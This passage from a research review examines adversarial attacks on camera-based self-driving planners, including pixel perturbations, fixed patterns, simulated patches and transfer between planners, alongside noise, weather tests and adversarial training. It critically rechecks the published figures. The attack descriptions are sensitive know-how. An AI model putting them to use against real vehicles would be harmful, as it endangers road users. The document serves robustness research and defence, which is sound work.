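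For each scene, the attack searches for a perturbation that pushes the planner's output towards three kinds of bad driving: moving far ahead without swerving, drifting sideways, and braking abruptly. It uses only the planner's output, so it doesn't need the human driver's path or the positions of other vehicles.

| Planner | PDM score, unaltered | PDM score, attacked | Collision rate | Rate of leaving the drivable area |
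|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

These are large effects for a change that people would hardly notice. The highest collision rate in this test was 50.7%. The paper's conclusion gives it as 60.4%, but that figure is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the drivable area.

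Bouzidi and colleagues also report a success rate of 100% on every planner, but they count any fall in the PDM score as a success. The published rates also appear to be fractions of driving logs (continuous recordings that each contain many scenes). All the rates in this test are multiples of 1/70 (44.29% is 31/70 and 95.71% is 67/70), and 70 is close to the 68 logs in the half of the test set they used. A rate of 100% therefore probably means that the average score fell in every log. On GTRS-Dense, the rates of collision and of leaving the drivable area add up to only 36%, so most attacked plans probably did neither.

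GTRS-Dense lost the smallest share of its score, 40%. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to its several scoring heads, but GTRS-Aug has the same kinds of heads and lost 73%.

An attack tuned to GTRS-Dense would probably do more harm than the main table shows. To compute gradients, Bouzidi and colleagues replaced the planner's abrupt choice of one candidate with a weighted average of all candidates. For the GTRS planners, they took the weights from the head that rates resemblance to human driving, so the gradient didn't pass through the safety heads that also affect the choice. The attack's three aims can also conflict. In a smaller test, dropping the braking aim lowered GTRS-Dense's score further, from 0.38 to 0.32, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.19 to 0.15.

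The planners also performed differently on unaltered images, where the GTRS versions collided in 8 to 11% of scenes and DiffusionDrive in 1%. A ranking by percentage loss therefore reflects both each planner's resistance to attack and its performance without one.

### Why the aim of the attack matters

Bouzidi and colleagues compared DERAIL with three other attacks, using the same pixel budget and number of optimisation steps for each. The first tries to move the encoder's features as far as possible from their original values. The second increases the planner's error against the recorded answers. The third, DP-Attacker, comes from research on robot arms and increases the network's training loss, which for a diffusion planner includes the denoising error. The table gives the percentage fall in the PDM score.

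| Aim of the attack | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the encoder's features | −0.1 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Increase the planner's error | 15.9 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 16.8 |
| Increase the training error (DP-Attacker) | 34.2 | 24.3 | 44.7 | 16.4 |
| Cause unsafe driving (DERAIL) | 60.0 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 39.8 |

DERAIL did the most harm to all four planners. The feature attack lowered each GTRS planner's score by about a fifth but left DiffusionDrive's practically unchanged (the minus sign means the score rose slightly). This agrees with the UniAD experiment in *RobustE2E*, where the noise that most damaged intermediate results did not damage the plan most.

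To find out why the aims differ so much, Bouzidi and colleagues compared the gradients of DERAIL and DP-Attacker with those of a separate objective designed to cause collisions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On two logs, DERAIL's average similarity to the collision objective was 0.35 and 0.50, while DP-Attacker's was close to zero on both. DP-Attacker still raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 21%.

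The feature attack's failure on DiffusionDrive is harder to interpret. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that a planner with only two refinement steps leaves its scoring head enough margin to recover. They didn't test this by varying the number of steps, and DiffusionDrive differs from the GTRS planners in other ways, including its image encoder, its 20 candidates and its use of lidar.

The attack may also have barely changed DiffusionDrive's features, a possibility that can't be ruled out because the paper doesn't report how far they moved. If the search starts from the unaltered image, the original and attacked features are identical at that point and neither of the attack's distance measures provides a useful gradient, so the search may stall. The appendix gives the starting point for the other three attacks but not for this one. Measuring the feature change under both the feature attack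 and DERAIL would show whether the feature attack had this problem.

Defences that act only on the encoder should be tested with attacks on the planner's final path as well as on its features. On the GTRS planners, DERAIL lowered the score by two to four times as much as the feature attack did. A defence could halve the average change in the features and pass a test that uses a feature attack, yet leave the planner sensitive to the few changes that switch it to an unsafe path.

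Despite this result, encoder defences may still be useful. DERAIL's perturbations also reach the planner through the encoder, so an encoder that kept every feature change too small to overcome the scoring head's margins would stop them.

### Smaller budgets and longer searches

Bouzidi and colleagues varied the budget only for GTRS-Aug. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 79 scenes (30.38%, for instance, is 24 out of 79), so one collision would change the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

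| Budget | PDM score | Collision rate | Rate of leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.48 | 30.4% | 25.3% |
| 4/255 | 0.31 | 44.9% | 39.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.25 | 50.6% | 43.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.23 | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| 32/255 | 0.22 | 54.4% | 46.8% |

On unaltered images, GTRS-Aug scored 0.84 with a collision rate of 11.4% in what appear to be the same scenes. A change of two brightness levels therefore cut its score by more than 40% and caused about 15 additional collisions. In those 15 or so scenes, the true safe radius must be below 2/255, whatever the certification method. A defence certified up to 1/255 could be useful for some scenes, but it would not reach the smallest budget in this test.

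The damage hardly grows above 8/255. This could mean that the remaining scenes are hard to turn into a crash, for example because the road ahead is empty, or that the search didn't fully use the larger budget.

Longer searches found more harmful perturbations. At 8/255, the collision rate on GTRS-Aug rose from 32% after 5 optimisation steps to 52% after 25 and 61% after 50. The main experiment used 20 steps, so its collision rates are lower than the same attacker could achieve with more computing time. For GTRS-DP, Bouzidi and colleagues also had to simplify the planner during the search because their graphics card ran out of memory. They reduced the number of proposals from 100 to 4 and cut the full series of refinement steps to 5.

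### Side cameras and a single pattern for every frame

The success rates in the tests of other cameras are all 80%, 90% or 100%, which suggests a sample of ten logs. DiffusionDrive lost about half of its score when only the left or right camera was attacked (51% and 50%), nearly as much as when the front camera was attacked (58%). Defending only the front camera would therefore leave it very vulnerable to attacks on the side cameras. The GTRS planners depended much more on the front view. GTRS-DP lost 74% of its score in attacks on the front camera, 19% on the left and 7% on the right, while GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense lost between 12% and 18% in attacks on either side camera.

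Computing a new perturbation for every frame is too slow in a moving car, so Bouzidi and colleagues also tested a single perturbation on all frames from the front camera.

| Planner | Score loss, new pattern per frame | Score loss, one fixed pattern | Collision rate, one fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 57.8% | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 73.8% | 75.6% | 44.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 65.1% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
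| GTRS-Dense | 46.6% | 28.1% | 15.2% |

The fixed pattern kept most of its effect, unlike the one that Wang and colleagues tried on UniAD. On GTRS-DP it lowered the score slightly more than the individual patterns did. A perfect search for each frame would do at least as much harm as a fixed pattern, since it could choose that same pattern. This result is therefore further evidence that the attack on individual frames fell short of the worst case.

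These results make the threat more practical, though the attacker still needs the planner's weights and a way to alter the camera feed. Bouzidi and colleagues don't describe a separate set of recordings for testing the fixed pattern, so it's unclear how well it would work on roads that weren't used to design it.

### Simulated patches

To test patches, Bouzidi and colleagues selected scenes with a vehicle 5 to 10 m away and pasted a pattern onto the nearest vehicle in the recorded image, using the dataset's labels to place it exactly. As a control, they pasted randomly coloured patches that covered the same part of the vehicle but were not designed as an attack.

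| Planner | Collision rate, no patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch | PDM score, no patch → DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 0.91 → 0.79 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.93 → 0.86 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.91 → 0.88 |

The random patches had little effect, so covering part of the vehicle doesn't explain the collisions. On DiffusionDrive, the designed patch also raised the share of plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%, but it didn't raise the rate of leaving the drivable area. The patch seems mainly to make the planner drive into traffic ahead.

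The random patches also show that the success rate, the share of cases in which a patch lowers the score, is a poor measure of harm. Their success rates were 42 to 55%, about what one would expect if tiny changes moved the score up or down at random. The designed patches reached 51 to 69%. These rates are consistent with a sample of 67 logs, which would mean that on GTRS-Aug the designed patch lowered the score in 34 logs and the random patch in 32. Yet the designed patch more than tripled the collision rate, so most of the harm must have come from a minority of logs.

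In a separate test on one log, the success rate could only be 0 or 100%. A random patch had a 100% success rate on GTRS-Aug after lowering the planner's score by 0.01%, and on DiffusionDrive after lowering its score by 9.5%. Bouzidi and colleagues write that the random patch left collision rates unchanged in this test, but DiffusionDrive's rose from 16.7% to 25%. The log seems to contain 12 usable scenes, so the rise is one extra collision. The designed patch caused two more collisions than the unaltered images did.

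A larger problem is that Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a patch on each log and scored it on the same log. They call the patch universal because it works across the scenes in a log, but they report no results for other logs. Someone sticking a patch on a van can't know in advance which streets and vehicles the target car will meet, so the 13.6% collision rate is probably too high an estimate for such an attack.

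### Weak transfer between planners

Bouzidi and colleagues tested black-box attacks by designing a fixed pattern using each of their four planners and applying it to the other three, which gives 12 combinations.

Attack patterns transferred only weakly between planners in the GTRS family. A pattern designed on GTRS-DP lowered that planner's own score from 0.87 to 0.09, but GTRS-Dense's only from 0.86 to 0.78. A pattern designed on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.87 to 0.81. GTRS-Aug's score fell even less. The sample again seems to be 79 scenes, in which the strongest transferred pattern (from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense) caused about three additional collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues call the transfer statistically meaningful but don't report a statistical test.

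They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, but give no figures for these six combinations. They attribute the poor transfer to the two families' different encoders and image sizes. DiffusionDrive shrinks the camera images to 256 by 1,024 pixels and GTRS to 512 by 2,048, so fine details of a pattern may survive one resizing and disappear in the other. The GTRS planners share an encoder design and image size, which could explain the remaining effect within the family.

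This helps a planner with secret weights, but only against a simple attack. Bouzidi and colleagues didn't try the usual ways of improving transfer, such as designing one pattern on several planners at once or randomly resizing the images during the search, though they expect both to help.

### What happens when the plan moves the car

Because NAVSIM queries the planner only once per scene, DERAIL's results don't show whether a car would recover by replanning half a second later. On a real road, other drivers might also avoid some of the collisions by braking.

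Attacks in the CARLA simulator give a rough idea of what feedback does. *RobustE2E* added a fixed noise pattern to the cameras of a simulated car driven by ST-P3. Over six runs, the average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5 out of 100, and the car drifted out of its lane and collided. The noise worked even though *RobustE2E* had computed it on real photographs from nuScenes, not on CARLA's computer graphics. But the noise limit was 0.2, which would be 51 brightness levels if it refers to the full pixel range, more than six times DERAIL's limit.

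Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, gave the attacker no access to the planner. They simulated blur from sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital noise that makes object detectors report nonexistent objects. They tested TransFuser and InterFuser, which use lidar as well as cameras. The driving score fell by up to 99%, and disturbing only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures. Keeping a planner's weights secret may therefore not protect it from cruder attacks, even though DERAIL's patterns transfer weakly. The evidence is thin, however, because all the drives used the same 1.1 km route with heavy traffic.

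Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that the rest of a driving system can block an attack that fools its camera network. They tested patches in the CARLA simulator on three older driving systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails. The attacker knew the weights of each camera network but nothing about the software that turned the network's output into steering and braking. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. On TCP, neither a random patch nor one designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting had any effect.

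Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane changed the direction that the TCP and NEAT networks predicted, but at first the cars kept to their lanes. Both systems have a rule that steers towards the next GPS point on the route if the predicted path strays too far from it. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the attack on TCP succeeded. NEAT still followed the road, probably because of the controller that converts its path into steering commands. They calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

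Wong and colleagues tested only two locations, and the planners in the DERAIL study are newer. Still, a similar rule might prevent some of the road departures that DERAIL caused. It would help less against the collisions, because a car that drives into the vehicle ahead may be following its route exactly.

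## Tests with noise, bad weather and accumulating errors

Random noise usually does less harm than an attack of the same size. DiffusionDrive's camera strip has 1,024 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values. For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose that changing any value by one brightness level shifts the margin between two candidates by the same tiny amount, up for some values and down for others. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all 786,432 shifts add up. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is only √786,432, or about 887, times a single shift, which makes the attack about 887 times as strong as the noise.

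Accidental disturbances can still cause crashes because many of them are large and persistent. Fog, for example, changes neighbouring pixels together, so its effects don't cancel out as those of random noise do, and it is still there when the planner makes its next plan. Errors can also build up through feedback. A slightly wrong plan moves the car off its intended path, and the next plan starts from there, with a view a little less like the human driving in the training data.

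### Noise in the car's motion

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this build-up in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator by adding noise to the acceleration and steering commands of five planners, all built by other groups. The noise pushes the car off course but doesn't disturb any images, which this simulator doesn't use. The test therefore shows how well a planner recovers from an error, whatever caused it.

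Independent noise takes a fresh random value at every step. At the strongest of three levels, its standard deviation σ is 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second for steering. Correlated noise keeps part of its previous value:

n_{k+1} = n_k − 2 × n_k × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε_k

Here n_k is the noise at step k, Δt is the length of a step in seconds and ε_k is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. The second term pulls the noise back towards zero, so an error fades over about half a second. Canevaro and colleagues use this noise to imitate crosswinds and misaligned wheels.

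The table gives nuPlan's driving score out of 100, averaged over three runs, with other traffic repeating its recorded motion.

| Planner | How it was made | No noise | Strongest independent noise | Strongest correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
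| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

Under correlated noise, the Diffusion Planner (a different system from DiffusionDrive) lost 37 points, PlanTF lost half its score, and CaRL lost 7 points. In one example, the Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the middle of its lane.

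Correlated noise did more harm than independent noise, even though it was weaker at any given moment, because its successive errors point the same way. Both kinds use the same values of σ, but the pull towards zero keeps the correlated noise at a typical size of about half of σ. If the simulator takes ten steps a second and nothing corrects the car, the speed error from correlated noise approaches 1.6 times that from independent noise. Persistence matters even more for steering, because errors in the steering rate accumulate into errors in wheel angle, then heading, then sideways position.

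The Diffusion Planner's scores under the two kinds of strong noise differed by 10 points, but the standard deviation between runs was about 7.5 points under both, so the difference could partly be chance. PlanTF's 9-point difference is much more certain, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 1.0. Correlated noise lowered scores more than the other kind at every level for all four planners other than CaRL.

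Canevaro and colleagues think that CaRL coped well because it was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a planner drives in simulation, is rewarded for good results and has to recover from its own mistakes. The imitation planners learned mainly from recordings of people who were already driving well, although their training also included some artificially shifted starting positions. But CaRL's reward for progress, safety and comfort also resembles the nuPlan score, and the study does not show how much of its lead comes from the reward and how much from practice. PDM-Closed contains no neural network and still lost 22 points, so a planner can do badly on this test without having an oversensitive network.

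The benchmark also includes 1,182 scenes from German cities and San Francisco, converted from drone recordings and crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. Canevaro and colleagues write that noise compounds the difficulty of these unfamiliar places, but their figures don't show this. Correlated noise lowered the Diffusion Planner's score by 41% in the ordinary scenes and only 20% in the new ones (from 37.5 to 30.0). PlanTF's loss was also smaller in the new scenes, at 32% compared with 49%. One possible reason is that a car in the new scenes can stray 3 m outside the drivable area before it counts as a violation, compared with 0.3 m in ordinary nuPlan, and the wider margin would hide much of the drift.

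The nearest equivalent for camera-based planners is the second stage of NAVSIM v2, which restarts the planner from shifted positions. In results collected in *GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026), DiffusionDrive's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.0 in the first stage to 82.1 in the second, and its lane-keeping score from 90.8 to 49.2. The artificial images in the second stage probably account for some of both drops.

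### Plans that change from frame to frame

A car follows only the first part of each plan before a new one replaces it. Suppose it is approaching an obstacle it could pass on either side. One plan goes left, then a slight change in the input makes the next plan go right. Either plan would be safe if the car followed it to the end. But if the plans keep alternating, the sideways movements cancel and the car drives straight at the obstacle. The original NAVSIM test would miss this failure because it scores a single plan per scene.

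*SanD-Planner* (2026) reports this behaviour in a small robot with a diffusion planner. When its developers removed the input about the previous plan, the robot often collided near symmetrical obstacles such as pillars. The diffusion model generated widely scattered paths around them, and the scoring part selected the best one again at each step, so the robot kept switching sides.

Giving the planner the car's past motion steadies it but creates another risk. Human drivers mostly go on doing what they were just doing, so a network can do well in training by simply continuing the past motion. It may then fail to react when the scene changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Forcing Planner*, try to control this influence. At each refinement step, their network predicts the path twice, once with the car's past motion and once with noise in its place, and combines the two:

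prediction = without history + w × (with history − without history)

With w = 0 the planner ignores past motion, and with w = 1 it fully uses the prediction made with history. For that prediction, noise almost hides the past motion at first, then clears quickly over the refinement steps. Zhang and colleagues do this to keep the past from influencing the new path too strongly.

Zhang and colleagues tested their planner in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. It met the comfort standard in 97% of the 99 high-speed scenarios, compared with 61% for the ordinary Diffusion Planner. This is good evidence of steadier driving, and the new planner also had slightly fewer collisions overall. But it stayed within the drivable area in only 92.5% of all 1,118 scenarios, compared with 97.3% for the Diffusion Planner, and in right turns it did so in 88.8%, compared with 94.9%. These results are consistent with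 the new planner keeping to its earlier direction for too long, though Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

These experiments added no noise to the input, so they are only indirect evidence that small input changes make plans unstable. A diffusion planner that starts from new random noise each time can produce different plans even if the scene hardly changes. PlanTF, which doesn't use diffusion, drove comfortably in 95% of the same high-speed scenarios. Yet it had the lowest scores of all under the motion noise in *Shift & Drift*, so smooth driving in normal conditions is a poor guide to how well a planner recovers.

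### Simulated snow, rain and fog

nuScenes-C is a version of the nuScenes validation set with artificially degraded sensor data. It offers 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Two papers with the same first author use its snow, rain and fog to test new planners. GraphWorld represents nearby vehicles as a graph and learns how the situation around the car is likely to develop. DIVER, which Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, combines a diffusion planner with reinforcement learning. The table gives the collision rate three seconds ahead, in per cent.

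| Planner | Unaltered | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| MomAD | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GraphWorld | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DIVER | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

SparseDrive, the planner on which GraphWorld builds, had about three times as many collisions in bad weather as on the original images. GraphWorld's collision rate rose by less than 50%. Its rate on the original images was slightly higher than SparseDrive's, so its advantage in bad weather doesn't simply reflect better planning in general. The component tests in *GraphWorld* use unaltered data, so they don't show which part of the design helps in fog.

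nuScenes has 6,019 validation samples, so 0.58% is only about 35 collisions and 0.29% about 17. Many samples come from the same drives, half a second apart, so the collisions are not independent. The gap between SparseDrive and GraphWorld may well be real, but GraphWorld and DiffusionDrive differ by less than one collision in fog. *GraphWorld* claims the best overall robustness in its weather table, which leaves out DIVER even though several of its other tables include it. DIVER's published rates are lower than GraphWorld's in all three kinds of weather, equivalent to one to three fewer collisions.

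Both sets of results are open-loop and come from the new planners' developers. Neither paper gives the severity level, so the tests are hard for others to repeat. An open-loop test also can't show whether a car in fog would drift, because each plan starts from the human driver's position. Software that draws snow over a clear photograph only approximates poor visibility on a real road.

### Image noise, wrong calibration and late frames

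*FlowAD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds to SparseDrive a model of how the scene appears to flow past the moving car. The paper compares the two planners on nuScenes under other everyday faults: noisy images, calibration errors and delayed frames. These tests were also open-loop.

Image noise made almost no difference. SparseDrive's average L2 error rose from 0.58 to 0.60 m and FlowAD's from 0.52 to 0.53 m. This result is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues don't give the strength of the noise. They also describe it as Gaussian noise in the text but Gaussian blur in the table heading. Blur would remove fine detail from the image instead of adding random specks.

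One test simulated poor calibration by multiplying the parameters of the cameras and of the car's position by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05. This raised SparseDrive's error to 0.65 m and its collision rate from 0.06% to 0.08%. FlowAD's error rose to 0.56 m and its collision rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. A focal length that is 5% wrong changes the distance inferred from an object's apparent size by 5%, or 1.5 m for a car 30 m ahead. However, multiplication leaves any parameter with a value of zero unchanged. The test may therefore miss the effects of a camera being knocked sideways, which would not produce this pattern of errors.

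To simulate delays, Guo and colleagues randomly replaced the current frame with one up to two frames old. If the frames were nuScenes's usual half second apart, the oldest images were one second late, and a car travelling at 10 m/s would have moved 10 m in that time. FlowAD's L2 error nevertheless rose by only 0.01 m, and its collision rate stayed at 0.05%. These small changes may reflect the test more than the planner's robustness, because most nuScenes scenes involve driving straight ahead, where an old image leads to much the same plan as a new one.

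Guo and colleagues' own measure of reaction time is more revealing. It counts the frames from a new command, such as "turn left", until the plan comes within 0.5 m of the human driver's position three seconds ahead. When they combined all three faults, FlowAD's average delay rose from 0.91 to 2.17 frames, an increase of about 0.6 seconds at two frames a second, while its L2 error over the whole dataset rose only from 0.52 to 0.57 m. An average over thousands of easy scenes can hide slower reactions in the few where the car has to turn.

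### Adjusting the network during a drive

Weather and sensor faults last long enough for a planner to adapt to them. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, update about 0.1% of a network's parameters while it runs, taking about 20 milliseconds per update on average. In each update, the system tries to make the network's perception more confident and also compares the position the planner predicted a moment ago with the car's actual position now. It discards any update that would make that earlier prediction worse.

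Averaged over several planners, the method recovered 36.4% of the L2 accuracy lost to severe corruptions and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collision rate. For example, if fog raised a planner's error from 0.6 to 1.0 m, recovering 36.4% of the loss would lower it to about 0.85 m. On NAVSIM, the method recovered only 9.3% of the loss in PDM score, though it could make just one update per scene there.

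The gains may not carry over to closed-loop driving, where the planner controls the car. A human drove the car in these recordings, so every comparison between the planner's prediction and the car's actual position pulls the planner towards good driving. In closed-loop driving, if fog makes the planner drift to the left and the car follows, prediction and position will agree and the comparison will not detect the error. Fang and colleagues ran no closed-loop tests.

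### Does robustness to noise predict robustness to attack?

If planners responded equally to every pixel, as in the calculation at the start of this section, a noise test would be a good guide to how vulnerable they are to attacks. Halving the response to each pixel would halve the effect of both noise and attacks, although noise would have to be hundreds of times stronger than an attack to do the same damage.

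Robustness to bad weather doesn't imply robustness to attacks. A network trained on foggy images can learn to ignore the particular change that fog makes and remain as sensitive as before to every other change, including those an attacker would look for. Common test measures can also hide vulnerability to attacks, because they don't register small shifts in the margin. A planner whose margins have shrunk from 0.2 to 0.01 under noise still makes the same choices and gets the same score, but a much smaller attack could now change its plan.

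Bouzidi and colleagues used random patches as controls. These had almost no effect on three of their four planners, while designed patches of the same size caused more collisions on all four. A planner can therefore pass a test with random changes and still be vulnerable to an attack. But because the random patches had so little effect, this comparison can't show whether planners that handle noise better also handle attacks better.

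Comparing how planners rank under noise and under attack would require testing many of them under both, with the same scenes and measures. *RobustE2E* comes closest, since it includes natural corruptions as well as attacks, but it covers too few planners to compare rankings. Corruption tests of adversarially trained planners can show whether training against attacks also helps against noise. Separate studies have tested DiffusionDrive under each type of disturbance. Its collision rate rose from 0.16% to at most 0.39% in simulated weather on nuScenes, and from 1% to 38% under the DERAIL attack on NAVSIM. Because the datasets differ, the larger increase under attack can't be attributed to the type of disturbance alone.

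Planners can rank differently in different kinds of robustness test. DiffusionDrive had fewer collisions than SparseDrive in snow, rain and fog, but more on Adv-nuSc, a version of nuScenes in which other vehicles behave aggressively. Its average collision rate there was 1.67%, against 1.03% for SparseDrive. Adv-nuSc makes only the traffic adversarial and doesn't disturb the planner's perception of the scene, so it can't replace a test with pixel attacks.

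## Adversarial training experiments

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the planner learns to produce a good path in spite of them. Researchers write it as a min-max problem:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a recorded input, y the human driver's path, θ the network's weights, and δ a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss at the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The attack and the training have to alternate because each change to the weights makes the old perturbations out of date.

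Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the search takes a few steps along the gradient and trims any pixel change that exceeds ε. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a weight update with a five-step search takes about six times as much computation as one in ordinary training. If the search is too short, it finds only weak perturbations, and the network may learn to resist only those.

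### Why linked modules complicate the problem

UniAD has separate modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasts, occupancy forecasts and planning, each with its own training loss, so whoever designs the attack has to choose which loss it should increase. In *RobustE2E*, noise aimed at an intermediate task such as tracking did less damage to the plan than noise aimed at the plan itself, so training against tracking noise alone could leave the plan exposed. Adding up the losses doesn't solve this, because they have different units. If the tracking loss is 10 and the planning loss is 0.5, a 10% rise in the tracking loss adds 20 times as much to the sum as a 10% rise in the planning loss.

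Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a solution, MA²T, in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. MA²T injects noise into the images and before the input of every module. A weighted sum of the modules' losses guides all of this noise. During training, MA²T also adjusts the weights according to how far each module's loss has fallen. The noise injection resembles Wang and colleagues' attack on UniAD's internal features, and the two papers share several authors.

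An attacker who controls only the camera image can't set the noise in each module independently. MA²T therefore trains the planner partly against disturbances that such an attacker can't produce, which may reduce accuracy for no benefit. But the feature noise may substitute for harmful image perturbations that a short search fails to find.

Zhang and colleagues present MA²T as the first adversarial training method for end-to-end driving models. Three months earlier, *Robust and transferable end-to-end navigation against disturbances and external attacks* (2024) had used adversarial training for end-to-end navigation, with simulated disturbances and attacks in the sensor data. The claim to be first is easier to defend if it is limited to planners with several linked modules, such as UniAD.

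### What the training gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested MA²T on nuScenes recordings. The table gives the average L2 error.

| Planner | Training | Unaltered images | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Ordinary | 1.08 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD | MA²T | 1.28 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD | Ordinary | 0.73 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD | MA²T | 1.08 m | 1.24 m |

For UniAD, the training adds 0.20 m of error on unaltered images and removes 0.77 m under attack. If a share p of all images is under attack, the average error falls only when

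0.77 × p > 0.20 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 21%. For VAD, the cost is 0.35 m and the gain 0.11 m, so attackers would have to alter 76% of all images. No car on the road is likely to face attacks that often.

Average error is a poor guide to safety, though. An extra 0.20 m may do no harm on a wide road, and a reduction from 2.55 to 1.78 m could prevent a collision or still leave the car in the wrong lane. Collision rates on attacked and unaltered images would be a better basis for deciding whether to use adversarial training. If the training prevents crashes under attack and causes none otherwise, it is worth using even when attacks are very rare.

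The increase in error caused by an attack is an even more misleading measure. For VAD, this increase shrank from 0.62 to 0.16 m, a 74% reduction, but about three quarters of that reduction came from higher error on unaltered images and the rest from better planning under attack.

Plain adversarial training, without MA²T's additions, increased VAD's error both on unaltered images and under the strongest attack. Adversarial training can evidently make a planner worse overall if it isn't adapted to the planner's structure. It is also slow, taking about a day per epoch (one pass through the training data) for UniAD.

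After MA²T, VAD's planning error under some attacks was only 0.89 m, lower than the 1.08 m on unaltered images. An attack that succeeded in maximising this error could not have produced this result, since leaving the image unchanged would have given a higher error. These attacks may have raised the losses of other modules instead. Alternatively, the network may have adapted so much to noisy images in training that it performed worse on clean ones.

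### How strong were the attacks?

Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 and five attack steps, as *RobustE2E* did, but they don't state the pixel scale. If 0.2 is a fraction of the full range, it equals 51 brightness levels. *RobustE2E* supports this reading, because it gives the limit in a different test as 0.01 "relative to 255". But UniAD's standard settings subtract an average colour from each pixel without rescaling the result, so if the noise was added directly to the network's input, 0.2 would be a fifth of one brightness level.

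On the first reading, the search fell far short of the worst case. Wang and colleagues raised UniAD's error to 2.90 m in ten steps, with image changes of at most 8 levels. Those changes also fit within 51 levels, so a good search at the larger budget should have reached at least 2.90 m. The strongest attack on the ordinary UniAD reached only 2.55 m. On the second reading, Zhang and colleagues tested the defence only against image changes one fortieth the size of the common budget. In either case, the defended UniAD's error of 1.78 m is weak evidence of how it would fare against a thorough attack at 8/255.

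Zhang and colleagues also tested their defence against attacks adapted to it. Such tests are essential because a defence can block one method of attack and leave others open. But an adapted attack still needs a thorough search. Repeating the MA²T tests with 50 steps, several random starting points and a loss based only on the final path would give a much better estimate of the remaining weakness.

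UniAD and VAD both regress a single path, so these results also don't show whether MA²T would help a planner with a scoring head. The training would have to keep unsafe candidates from scoring higher than safe ones in such a planner, and a lower average path error doesn't guarantee that.

### Closed-loop driving and natural corruptions

In the CARLA simulator, MA²T made the planners more resistant to both attacks and natural corruptions. The size of the closed-loop benefit is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give VAD's driving score as 35.39 in a table and 26.87 in the text. They also report no driving score for the defended planners without an attack. The extra 0.35 m of open-loop error on VAD could mean slightly different but safe driving, or could build up into more crashes.

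*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, also tests attacks in closed loop, using a simpler system in CARLA. One network finds the lane, and a second uses the camera image and the lane to choose a steering angle. Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane network needed much larger budgets to do similar harm. Before adversarial training, attacks raised the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Adversarial training of the steering network alone made the car's driving consistently safer.

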